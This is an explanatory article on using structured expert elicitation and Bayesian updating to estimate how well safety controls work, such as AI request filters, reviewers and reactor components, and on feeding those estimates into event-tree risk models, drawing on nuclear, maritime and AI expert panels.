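# Asking experts how well safety controls work, and tracing their answers through a risk model

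## What a control's effectiveness is, and why experts are asked about it

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for expressing an expert's beliefs about an unknown quantity as probabilities. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that they have too few observations to estimate. One common use is judging how effective a control is. A control is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as a one-way valve in a reactor's piping, an inspection, a repair, or a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system.

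Control effectiveness is how much a control lowers a stated risk under stated conditions. The definition includes conditions because the same control can work well in one setting and badly in another. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, treat a system's reliability as a function of how people design, build, use, maintain and later change it. An effectiveness figure for a filter therefore means little without the filter's version, its settings and a description of the people trying to get past it.

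If a control either stops an event or lets it through, its effectiveness is measured by one number, the miss probability, which is the probability that it fails to stop an event it should stop. A filter with a miss probability of 10% stops 90% of what it should. Other controls only weaken a harm. For example, some reactor buildings contain an ice condenser, a store of ice that cools escaping steam and traps part of the radioactive material the steam carries. Engineers rate it by a decontamination factor, the amount of radioactive material going in divided by the amount coming out.

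### Event trees and an invented example

A risk model is a diagram with numbers, used to calculate how often a harm occurs, given the events and controls that precede it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. An event tree is one way to draw the steps. It starts from an initiating event and forks at each control, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each route through the tree is a possible sequence of events, and its probability is the product of the branch probabilities along it.

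In an invented example, an AI service receives 500 seriously harmful requests a year. An automatic filter checks each one, human reviewers check whatever the filter passes, and a request does harm only if both miss it. We assume for now that the filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and the reviewers miss 20% of those that reach them.

| Route through the tree | Probability | Requests a year, on average |
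|---|---|---|
| Filter stops the request | 0.90 | 450 |
| Filter misses, reviewers stop it | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 40 |
| Filter misses, reviewers miss | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 10 |

The 20% applies only to requests that have already got past the filter. These may well be harder to catch, so reviewers' miss rate on ordinary harmful requests can't be used here. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows either miss probability.

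### Stating a belief about a miss probability

An analyst who has studied the filter might think that it misses about 9% of harmful requests, but that the true figure could be 3% or, less plausibly, 20%. A probability distribution expresses such a belief precisely. It spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values, with more on those the analyst finds more credible. Analysts often summarise a distribution by its quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the unknown quantity falls with a stated probability, and the 50% quantile is called the median.

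The beta distribution is convenient for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and gives each possible miss probability q a weight proportional to q^(a−1) × (1−q)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). For example, Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and a median of about 9%. It puts a 5% chance on values below 2% and a 5% chance on values above 23%, which is close to what the analyst just described.

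One reason not to rely on a best guess alone is that a single number doesn't show how wrong it might be. *Severe Accident Risks*, a study of reactor accidents published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1990, used distributions instead of single best estimates for the most uncertain inputs. It warned that a risk figure computed from best estimates has no simple relation to the mean or the median of the full distribution of risk.

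This lack of knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, differs from chance variation, which they call aleatory uncertainty. Even if someone knew that exactly 2% of the harmful requests get past both controls, the yearly count of harms would still vary around 10, landing between 5 and 15 in about nine years out of ten, and no amount of testing would narrow that range. Suppose instead that the filter's miss probability is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average forecast is still 10 harms a year, but the service actually averages either 2 or 18, and tests of the filter would soon show which.

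The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends on the model. Bedford and colleagues describe an account in which epistemic uncertainty is whatever the analyst intends to learn about within the model, and aleatory uncertainty is the rest. For example, if a model has one miss probability for all requests, which requests slip through is pure chance, but if each language has its own miss probability, some of that chance becomes something the analyst can learn about. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about AI systems to lack of knowledge. The historical record is sparse, outside researchers lack access to the AI models, and developers fit a system's internal workings to data instead of specifying them, so they have no complete blueprint to reason from.

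### Updating the belief with test results

The distribution an analyst holds before using new data is the prior, and the distribution afterward is the posterior. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each possible value of the unknown quantity by the probability of seeing the actual data if that value were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the values that make the data more likely.

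For a miss probability the algebra is short. If the control misses k times in n tests, the probability of that result for a given q is proportional to q^k × (1−q)^(n−k). Multiplying by the beta prior adds the exponents and gives q^(a+k−1) × (1−q)^(b+n−k−1), which is another beta distribution. So:

prior Beta(a, b), with k misses in n tests, gives posterior Beta(a+k, b+n−k).

Say the service's staff send the filter 40 harmful test requests and it misses 3. The prior Beta(2, 18) becomes Beta(5, 55). The mean falls from 10% to 8.3%, and the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles narrows from 2–23% to about 3–15%. The rule assumes that the tests are independent of one another once q is fixed. It also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones real users send, which is often untrue.

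The posterior mean is (a+k)/(a+b+n), so a prior counts for as much as a+b tests. If a second analyst distrusts filters and starts from Beta(8, 12), with a mean miss rate of 40%, the same 40 tests bring that estimate to 18%, compared with the first analyst's 8.3%. With reviewers still missing 20%, the two would forecast about 18 and about 8 harms a year. With 400 tests and 30 misses, their estimates would be 9.0% and 7.6%, and the choice of prior would matter little. A prior needs a defensible origin when tests are scarce, because that is when it affects the estimate most.

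### Why test data run short

New controls have no track record. The NRC's 1990 study relied mainly on failure rates from all commercial nuclear plants, partly because some of the plants it covered had not run long enough to produce adequate data of their own. A filter that its developer replaces every few months may never build up a record.

Measuring how often a control fails takes many trials if failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a miss probability is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a miss, because a control that misses one time in a thousand still has a 5% chance of passing that many. Ordinary operation seldom provides that many trials, especially for controls against accidents that hardly ever begin. The NRC's analysts asked a panel of experts how likely one such rare failure was, in which check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction,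 fail in a way that lets reactor coolant escape into connected piping.

Adversaries pose a different problem because they make old data misleading. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a detector for phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. An attacker's first 100 failures shape the 101st attempt, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally difficult, and a model that assumes they are will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. A long run of successful blocks is then weaker evidence about next month than the beta formula implies.

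Even plentiful data can measure the wrong thing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that AI benchmarks mostly indicate whether a capability exists and provide little information about how likely or how damaging its use would be. Developers may leave failures out of incident reports, and the reports often omit which tools an attacker used or how much the AI contributed.

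Experts can help here because they may have knowledge beyond the test results for this control, such as how similar filters failed, what attackers are trying now, and how tired reviewers get. The NRC's current staff manual, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), presents elicitation as a way to evaluate and combine existing knowledge when collecting more data is impractical, and expressly not as a substitute for collecting it. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to anchor on. Bedford and colleagues report psychological experiments showing that simply asking people for probabilities does not yield accurate ones, which is why elicitation needs a procedure.

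### Where formal elicitation came from

One root of this use of experts is the Delphi method, which uses repeated anonymous questionnaires with feedback between rounds. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, an American research organisation. In an early trial, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows participants seated in separate cubicles to keep their answers independent. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer stated that the aim was to obtain the most reliable consensus a group could give. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments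 in Group Prediction*, found that a wide spread of answers in the first round usually narrowed later. People can converge on a wrong answer, though, and Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, judged the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Nuclear engineers instead needed a probability distribution for each uncertain input to a risk model. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. It relied heavily on expert judgement but, as *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* notes, had no comprehensive analysis of uncertainty. The NRC's 1990 study, known as NUREG-1150, set out to supply one for five American plants. Its first round of elicitation used mainly in-house experts and project staff, and peer reviewers criticised it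 strongly. The project then started again, this time training the experts in probability, interviewing them privately and recording their reasoning in writing. Seven panels of 3 to 10 experts assessed 28 issues, from check valves to the strength of containment buildings. Keeney and von Winterfeldt, in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (1991), put the total at about 1,000 probability distributions from about 40 experts. Peer reviewers thought much better of this second attempt. Their approval is evidence that the procedure was sounder, but only weak evidence that the distributions were right, because severe reactor accidents are too rare to check most of them. The NRC has since used elicitation for earthquake hazards, pipe breaks and human error.

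AI risk assessors have adopted the method because they also lack data and, lately, have a regulatory reason to produce estimates. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Providers that sign the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, commit to modelling each systemic risk and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The chapter's listed ways to gather information include expert interviews and panels, and its listed safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work, including the chance that someone circumvents them.

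The Code does not tell signatories how to get the numbers. It refers to "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Touzet and colleagues propose structured elicitation for unknowns such as the probability that a safeguard fails, and researchers have already used it in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. None of this requires a provider to elicit a distribution for its filter. A signatory may express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", although it is hard to see how anyone could use that word to set a safety margin.

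## Writing a question about a control that experts can answer

An analyst can't use the answer to "Does this control work?" in a calculation, any more than a rating of "moderate". Before approaching an expert, the analyst has to turn the question into one about a quantity with a definite place in the risk model. The wording has to be exact enough that if two experts give different numbers, they disagree about the control and not about what the question meant.

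### Four forms of effectiveness

The table lists four ways to express effectiveness and the formula for using each one in a model. N is the number of threatening events a year, and H₀ is the number of harms a year without the control. The examples again use the filter and the human reviewers.

| Form | Harms a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss probability of each control, q₁ and q₂ | N × q₁ × q₂ | 500 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 10 |
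| Proportional reduction, κ | (1 − κ) × H₀ | Both controls together, κ = 0.98: 0.02 × 500 = 10 |
| Risk with the control, H₁, and without it, H₀ | H₁ if the control is in place, H₀ if not | 10 with the filter, 25 with reviewers alone |
| Probability r that a repair removes a fault | Harms from other causes + (1 − r) × harms from the fault, on average | 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 |

Tests measure a miss probability directly, but the result depends on whether it is counted per request or per person. Suppose each person wants one harmful answer and rephrases a blocked request up to twice. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, about 27% of people succeed (1 − 0.9³). The filter's miss probability is then 10% per request and 27% per person, and an analyst whose event tree starts from people has to use 27%.

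Proportional reduction needs no count of individual events. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Residual risk is (1 − κ) times the agent's risk before controls, where κ runs from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete protection. Dixon suggests estimating κ from incident counts. If a human approval process reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. This is simple, but it treats the whole drop as the effect of the control, even if other things changed in the meantime. If attempts had halved for an unrelated reason, the approval process would have cut incidents from 50 to 20, and κ would be only 0.6.

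A miss probability of 10% means a proportional reduction of 90% only if no other control would have caught the same requests. Suppose the reviewers, working without a filter, would miss 5% of all 500 harmful requests, or 25 a year. With the filter in front of them, 10 a year do harm. The filter stops 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but adding it reduces harm by 60%, because the reviewers would have caught most of the easy ones anyway.

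Estimating the risk with and without a control suits a measure, such as a law, that acts on more routes to harm than anyone can map. However, the two estimates are usually correlated. An expert who is unsure whether the reviewers alone would let through 15 or 40 requests a year probably expects the figure with the filter to be lower in the first case than in the second. If the analyst samples the two numbers independently in a simulation, some samples will show the filter increasing harm, even though the expert had no reason to expect that. The analyst can avoid this by asking for the risk without the control and then for the fraction of it that would remain.

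A repair either removes the fault or leaves it there. In the table's example, one fault in the filter causes 4 of the 10 harms a year, and engineers give a patch a 75% chance of removing it. The forecast is therefore 7 harms a year, although the service will actually average either 6 or 10 after the patch. An extra check that caught three quarters of the requests exploiting the fault would also give a forecast of 7, and the service would then average 7. A later section covers a case in which experts judged repairs to an underwater vehicle in this form. If the patch might create new faults, the model needs another term for them.

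### What the wording has to settle

Two experts who agree about how well a filter works could still answer "What is the filter's miss probability?" with 3% and 40%, because one pictured curious teenagers and the other pictured people who had spent a month testing phrasings. The question therefore has to specify the threat, meaning who is trying to get past the control, what they want and what resources they have. It also has to state the operating conditions, such as a filter's version, its blocking threshold and the languages it has to handle, or the workload of human reviewers.

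Quality of implementation is easier to overlook. An expert can assume that staff run the control as its designers intended, or can allow for neglect and bad configuration. Either will do if the question says which. If the experts assume good practice, the analyst has to add the chance of bad practice separately:

q = w × q_good + (1 − w) × q_poor

where w is the probability that the control is well run. Suppose a well-run filter misses 10% of harmful requests, a badly configured one misses 40%, and there is an 80% chance that this one is well run. The miss probability for the model is then 16%. If the reviewers' miss rate stays at 20%, the forecast rises from 10 harms a year to 16.

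The period a question covers determines which attackers and which version of the control the expert should imagine. A longer period also raises the probability that something happens at least once. A harm with a steady 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance over five years, so an answer without a stated period could be wrong by a factor of five even if the expert's judgement is sound.

Finally, the question has to specify which controls have already been applied. In the example, reviewers miss 5% of harmful requests in general but 20% of those that get past the filter. An expert who isn't told about the filter will reasonably answer 5%, and using that figure in the second branch of the tree gives a forecast of 2.5 harms a year when the right forecast is 10.

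A question about the reviewers that settles all this might read:

> This question is about requests for help with serious harm, as the attached policy defines it, that real users send during 2027 and that version 4 of the filter passes at its present threshold. If 1,000 of these requests reached the reviewers, and the reviewers kept their present staffing, training and workload, how many would they let through?

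Decision analysts check wording like this with the clarity test. A question passes if someone with a complete and accurate record of events could answer it without asking what any of the words meant. "Would the reviewers be effective?" fails, and the question above would also fail if the policy didn't define "serious harm".

A more detailed question gets an answer that applies to fewer situations. An answer about version 4 at one threshold may not hold for version 5, and it does not cover a heavier workload or a different mix of users. The analyst could write a separate question for every combination of conditions, but even four conditions with three settings each would require 81 questions.

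### Predictions instead of coefficients

Statisticians avoid asking all 81 by fitting a formula that links the outcome to the conditions. A common choice is a generalised linear model, which adds up the effects of the conditions on a transformed scale. For a miss probability q that depends on language, it could be

ln(q/(1 − q)) = β₀ + β₁x

where x is 0 for a request in English and 1 for a request in another language. The coefficients β₀ and β₁ are unknown, so they need priors. An analyst could ask an expert for β₁ directly, but it is the change in the logarithm of the odds of a miss, and nobody has ever watched one of those change.

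Asking experts for predictions is better than asking for coefficients, because coefficients depend partly on how the statistician codes the variables. Suppose the expert expects the filter to miss 5% of harmful requests in English and 20% of those in other languages. (If two thirds are in English, that averages to the 10% used so far.) Putting those values into the formula gives β₀ = −2.94 and β₁ = 1.56. If the statistician instead codes English as −1 and other languages as +1, the coefficients become −2.17 and 0.78, even though the expert's predictions about the filter are the same.

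Hosack, Hayes and Barry (2017), in *Prior elicitation for Bayesian generalised linear models*, used this approach, known as predictive elicitation, to assess three controls against ship collisions in Australian waters. The controls were pilotage, in which a mariner with local knowledge guides the ship; vessel traffic services, which monitor ships from the shore and advise them; and routeing systems, which organise traffic into set paths. In the experts' predictions, distance from the territorial sea baseline, the line along the coast from which a country measures its waters, was important to how well all three controls worked. The volume of traffic and the spread of ships' headings also mattered for traffic services and routeing. A single effectiveness figure for each control would not have shown these differences.

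The experts also predicted that pilotage and traffic services reinforce each other. This matters for the formula (1 − κ) × H₀, because an analyst who judges each control alone and multiplies the remaining fractions will understate their combined effect. The result is a structured statement of expert belief, not a measurement from collision records, but collision data can correct it later because the experts predicted things that such data can show.

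*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (Hosack, 2023), a later work on the same problem, sets out rules for such sessions. The facilitator asks only about observable quantities, in scenarios that are meaningful to the expert. The expert answers with quantiles or probabilities and never estimates a variance. Each answer concerns one quantity, because people are usually poor at judging joint probabilities. The statistician chooses the coding afterwards and can fit a different model to the same answers, so a disagreement about the model doesn't necessarily require calling the experts back.

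Asking about one quantity at a time doesn't capture how the expert's errors are related. If the filter proves worse than expected in English, it may well be worse in other languages too. Hosack handles this by asking about imaginary results. After the expert has given both predictions, the facilitator might say, "Suppose a large test showed that the filter misses 15% of harmful requests in English, not 5%. What would your median for the other languages be now?" If it stays at 20%, the expert regards the two miss rates as unrelated, but if it jumps to 40%, the prior has to link them.

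The number of imagined requests also matters. A count out of 20 mixes the expert's uncertainty about the filter with the luck of which 20 requests arrive. If the true miss rate is 10%, luck alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 6.7 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 6.5 points of uncertainty in the Beta(2, 18) prior. With 1,000 requests, luck contributes only about 1 point, so the answer almost entirely reflects the expert's uncertainty about the filter. Hosack therefore has experts think of the average over a very large sample, so they don't have to correct for chance themselves.

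Another advantage of asking about observable quantities is that the answers can be checked. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with chatbots would complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did. The respondents also estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, given different results if the trial were repeated. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the chatbot group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A forecast of such an outbreak is nearly impossible to score on its own, but because the forecasters stated in advance how theirs would change with the trial's results, a new result can be used to update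 it.

### What four AI panels asked

Since 2024, several expert panels have judged measures against AI risks, answering very different questions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed specialists with a questionnaire. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study run at RAND. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study from MIT and the University of Queensland. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts collected for the Forecasting Research Institute.

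| Panel | Participants | What they judged | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts | 27 measures against four risks | Agreement on a 5-point scale that the measure would effectively reduce the risk |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 US experts, three rounds | 11 categories of law and policy | Desirability and feasibility |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, three rounds | 24 risks, with and without "pragmatic mitigations" | Probability of each of five levels of severity |
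| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters | One kind of epidemic, under several AI capabilities and safeguards | Probability in 2028 |

One of the questionnaire's 27 measures was filtering a model's inputs and outputs, the control in the running example. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 84% of the experts agreed that filtering would effectively reduce it. Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents, at 70% to 91%. These figures can't go into an event tree because they measure how many experts agree, not how much a control reduces harm. Someone who expects filtering to cut a risk by a tenth and someone who expects it to cut the risk by nine tenths can both tick "agree", and a modest control that every expert thinks is effective would score higher than a powerful one that experts disagree about. The ratings are more useful for choosing which controls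 deserve a proper elicitation. Even for that purpose, the sample is a limitation, since only a quarter of the 303 people approached replied, and industry supplied 8% of the replies although it made up 17% of those approached.

Uuk and colleagues held the quality of implementation constant by telling participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. It is legitimate to ask about this best case, but a model of what will happen also needs the probability w that the best case comes about.

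The RAND panel's answers bear on that probability. In January and February 2025 its members considered which measures were desirable and feasible, and they grew more sceptical of the feasibility of most categories from round to round. They thought mandatory audits were among the least promising options, and voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. In the earlier questionnaire, between 62% and 87% of the experts had agreed that independent audits before a model's release would effectively reduce risk. The two panels had different members and the measures weren't identical, but they needn't have disagreed about audits. People can believe that well-run compulsory audits would work and also doubt that a government will introduce them. A modeller could use that doubt to set w if the experts had given a probability that audits would be introduced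 by a given date, but not if they only called feasibility "uncertain".

The MIT and Queensland study did collect probabilities. For each risk, experts spread 100% over five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030, first under business as usual and then assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The top level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average probability of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21% under business as usual and 12% with mitigation. It fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

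These numbers have the with-and-without form, and the first pair implies a proportional reduction of about 43%. But "pragmatic mitigations" doesn't specify which controls would achieve that reduction, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages of policies. They kept the description short on purpose, because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have pulled answers towards it without meaning much to the respondents. That concern is reasonable, but the short description leaves analysts unable to attribute the 43% to a filter, a licence or any other control they might switch on and off in a model. The study is better suited to its stated purpose of ranking risks than to estimating the effects of controls.

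Anyone reusing the figures would face two smaller problems. First, the study also reports that mitigation lowered average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the steps on that scale are very unequal. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" went up to a million deaths, so half a point doesn't correspond to any particular number of lives. As the paper describes the levels, severe financial loss ends at $10 billion and catastrophic loss begins above $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Second, the five-year risk has to be converted to a yearly one before it is compared with yearly estimates from other sources. A risk of 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant.

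The biorisk study came closest to what a model needs. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Median probability |
|---|---|
| None stated (baseline) | 0.3% |
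| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The last condition combined two measures. AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The law would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

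Each answer has an outcome, a year and a condition, so an analyst can put it on a branch of the risk model. The conditions also keep the answers usable when forecasts of AI progress turn out to be wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had already given an answer for that situation, 1.5%.

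The medians give two correct effectiveness figures, depending on which risk is counted. Going from 1.25% to 0.4% removes 68% of the total risk, but 89% of the risk that AI added, because the baseline without AI was already 0.3%. A model that has a separate branch for epidemics without AI needs the second figure. The 0.4% also describes the two measures together, so we would need further answers from the experts to divide the effect between the AI companies and the DNA screeners.

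The change in the experts' median risk can differ from the median of the reductions they each estimate. For example, three experts might put the risk without a safeguard at 1%, 2% and 4%, and the risk with it at 0.5%, 0.2% and 3.2%. The median risk falls from 2% to 0.5%, a reduction of 75%, but the individual reductions are 50%, 90% and 20%, with a median of 50%. An analyst who wants a prior for the safeguard's effect should calculate the effect for each expert before combining the results, which requires keeping each expert's pair of answers.

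### Two numbers on one sheet

Even a question with a defined outcome and a stated scenario can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify the denominator. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found a clear case when they repeated a study of AI-assisted ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nine human experts answered the original questions. The repeat used two panels of five language-model panellists, each with the persona of a different security professional. One panel ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded.

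One task was to estimate the size of the ransom, and its sheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The risk model was meant to use the average among victims who pay, but the question was about the mean ransom across all successful attacks. Panellists could therefore start from $550,000 or from 30% of it, $165,000. In each panel, four of the five started from $165,000. With the least capable AI assistance, the panels' median first-round estimates were $180,000 and $175,000, while the human experts' median was $550,000. If the risk model treated the panels' figures as the average among victims who pay, they would imply that giving criminals an AI assistant cuts the average ransom by two thirds.

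The eight panellists arguably followed the wording more literally than the humans did, but their answers were wrong for the model, which had the payment rate on a separate branch. Multiplying $180,000 by the 30% payment rate counts that rate twice and gives an expected loss of $54,000 per successful attack, compared with $165,000 from the human answer.

A second round of discussion did not fix the mistake. The one Opus panellist who had started from the intended figure lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing a summary that showed it far above the rest. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that some of the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The Opus panellists' written rationales didn't mention the $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the models' reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces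 before its answer. When they reworded the question to state that the amount was conditional on payment, all ten panellists started within 6% of $550,000.

The same mistake can occur in the filter example. If a briefing sheet lists the filter's 10% miss rate beside the reviewers' 20% miss rate, an expert may answer 2%, the share of all harmful requests that gets past both. If the analyst enters that 2% as the reviewers' miss probability, the forecast drops from 10 harms a year to 1. To guard against this, the analyst can ask each expert to write down whether the percentage refers to all 500 harmful requests or only the 50 that the reviewers see.

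## Choosing and preparing experts, and drawing a distribution from each

Once the wording is settled, the analyst has to find people who can answer the question, give them the same facts and turn each person's beliefs into a probability distribution. There is plenty of guidance on how to do this but not much evidence. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that almost none of the choices an analyst faces had good experimental support.

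### Who can judge a control

An expert on a control should be someone who regularly makes judgements about that kind of control and then learns the outcome. Seniority and publications are weaker evidence of skill in judging probabilities. Weather forecasters, for example, state probabilities of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained, and their probabilities tend to match how often it does. According to the same group's full report, Bojke, Soares and colleagues' *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (2021), forecasters' skill doesn't carry over to other subjects, so an expert's experience should be with the kind of control being assessed.

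Few people who work with a filter fully meet that standard. Testers who attack it find out immediately whether each attempt worked, but their attempts may not resemble those of real users. Human reviewers see the harmful requests that the filter let through but not the ones it stopped, so they know something about how many it misses but not how many harmful requests there were in total. They are even less able to judge their own miss rate, because they learn of a mistake only if the harm comes to light.

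Skill at stating probabilities is also useful, but the reference case advises recruiting experts for their knowledge of the subject, because training can teach some of the skill with probabilities.

The engineer who built the filter may know it better than anyone, but also has the most to lose from a poor estimate. *Expert opinion in statistical models* (Kuhnert, Hayes and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar case in the Australian air force's guard-dog programme. Assessors rated puppies from 1 (best) to 5 on tasks such as retrieving a ball. Most scores fell between 2 and 4, but one assessor consistently gave a puppy 1s. Staff later explained that the assessor had fostered it. The assessor rated no other dogs, so the scores may have reflected either bias or an excellent puppy. An engineer's favourable estimate for their own filter is just as hard to interpret.

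This can happen even when the engineer is honest, because people who want a particular result recall the evidence for it more easily and examine that evidence less critically. People can also be biased in the opposite direction, as when someone whose job is to prevent disasters overstates the chance of one out of caution.

Bojke and colleagues advise excluding people with pronounced conflicts of interest, but warn that excluding everyone with a stake could remove those who know most, so they suggest balancing viewpoints instead. For example, *Pain score distribution* (2026) compared two kinds of elbow replacement using a panel that included some surgeons who mainly used one kind and some who mainly used the other. The organisers asked all of them to declare their interests. Balance works only if the opposing biases are about equally strong, and a company may have no staff who are biased against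 its own filter. It may be safer to have the filter's engineer supply facts and answer the panel's questions without giving an estimate.

Generalist forecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, have no stake in the filter and are used to stating probabilities. They could also help because few specialists also understand AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that some forecasters could match specialists on certain estimates, but left open whether this extends to technical questions, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Including forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the panel of forecasters and specialists described earlier greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the laboratory tasks. An analyst could reasonably add one or two forecasters to a panel of specialists and label their answers,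 so that readers can see whether the two groups differ.

Guidelines generally recommend 5 to 10 experts, and the reference case sets a minimum of five. In a study by Budescu and Chen that Bojke and colleagues cite, groups of 3 to 16 performed best and about six was the optimum, with more needed if the experts' knowledge overlapped. The benefit of adding people tails off because experts share some of their errors. If each of n experts has an error with standard deviation s, and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

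s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With s = 6 percentage points and ρ = 0.5, this is 4.6 points for six experts and 4.4 for twelve, and it never falls below 4.2 however many experts are added. Choosing more varied experts can reduce it more than adding experts does. If the six came from different teams and had seen different attacks, so that ρ was only 0.2, it would be 3.5.

### How experienced people misjudge controls

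The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) warns that unaided expert judgements are often biased, particularly judgements about how uncertain the experts should be. Three biases matter most when experts judge controls.

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a filter fails badly, people write reports and hold meetings about it, but when it works, it only adds a line to a log. An expert may therefore estimate too high a miss rate after a bad month, and too low a rate after a quiet one because experts can't recall misses that went unnoticed.

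Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little. Even arbitrary numbers can have this effect. The anchor might be a supplier's claim that its control blocks 99% of attacks. An expert who knows that the supplier used easy tests may lower the figure only to 97%, when their own experience would have suggested 90%.

Overconfidence leads experts to give ranges that are too narrow. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that some experts' 95% ranges contained the true value as little as 65% of the time. The first two biases contribute to overconfidence, because someone who considers only a few cases, or stays close to one number, underestimates how far off the truth could be.

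Test results also change a prior too little if it is too narrow. Beta(8, 72) has the same 10% mean as Beta(2, 18) but about half the spread, and it carries as much weight as 80 tests instead of 20. If the filter then misses 12 of 40 test requests, the Beta(2, 18) estimate rises to 23%, but the Beta(8, 72) estimate rises only to 17%.

### Evidence packs and practice questions

An evidence pack should weaken the effect of availability, because it reminds experts of cases they would otherwise forget. In *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects* (2024), clinicians adjusted a published treatment effect to suit their own health service. Two health economists first gathered evidence on possible biases in the research and on how quality of care and patient complexity differed between the original sites and the local service. They presented this evidence to the clinicians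 and ran the sessions.

A pack for the filter could follow the same plan. It would give miss rates for similar filters, explain how this service's users and languages differ, and point out weaknesses in the published tests. It should give totals for both successes and failures. The analyst should leave out irrelevant figures, since any number can anchor the experts' estimates.

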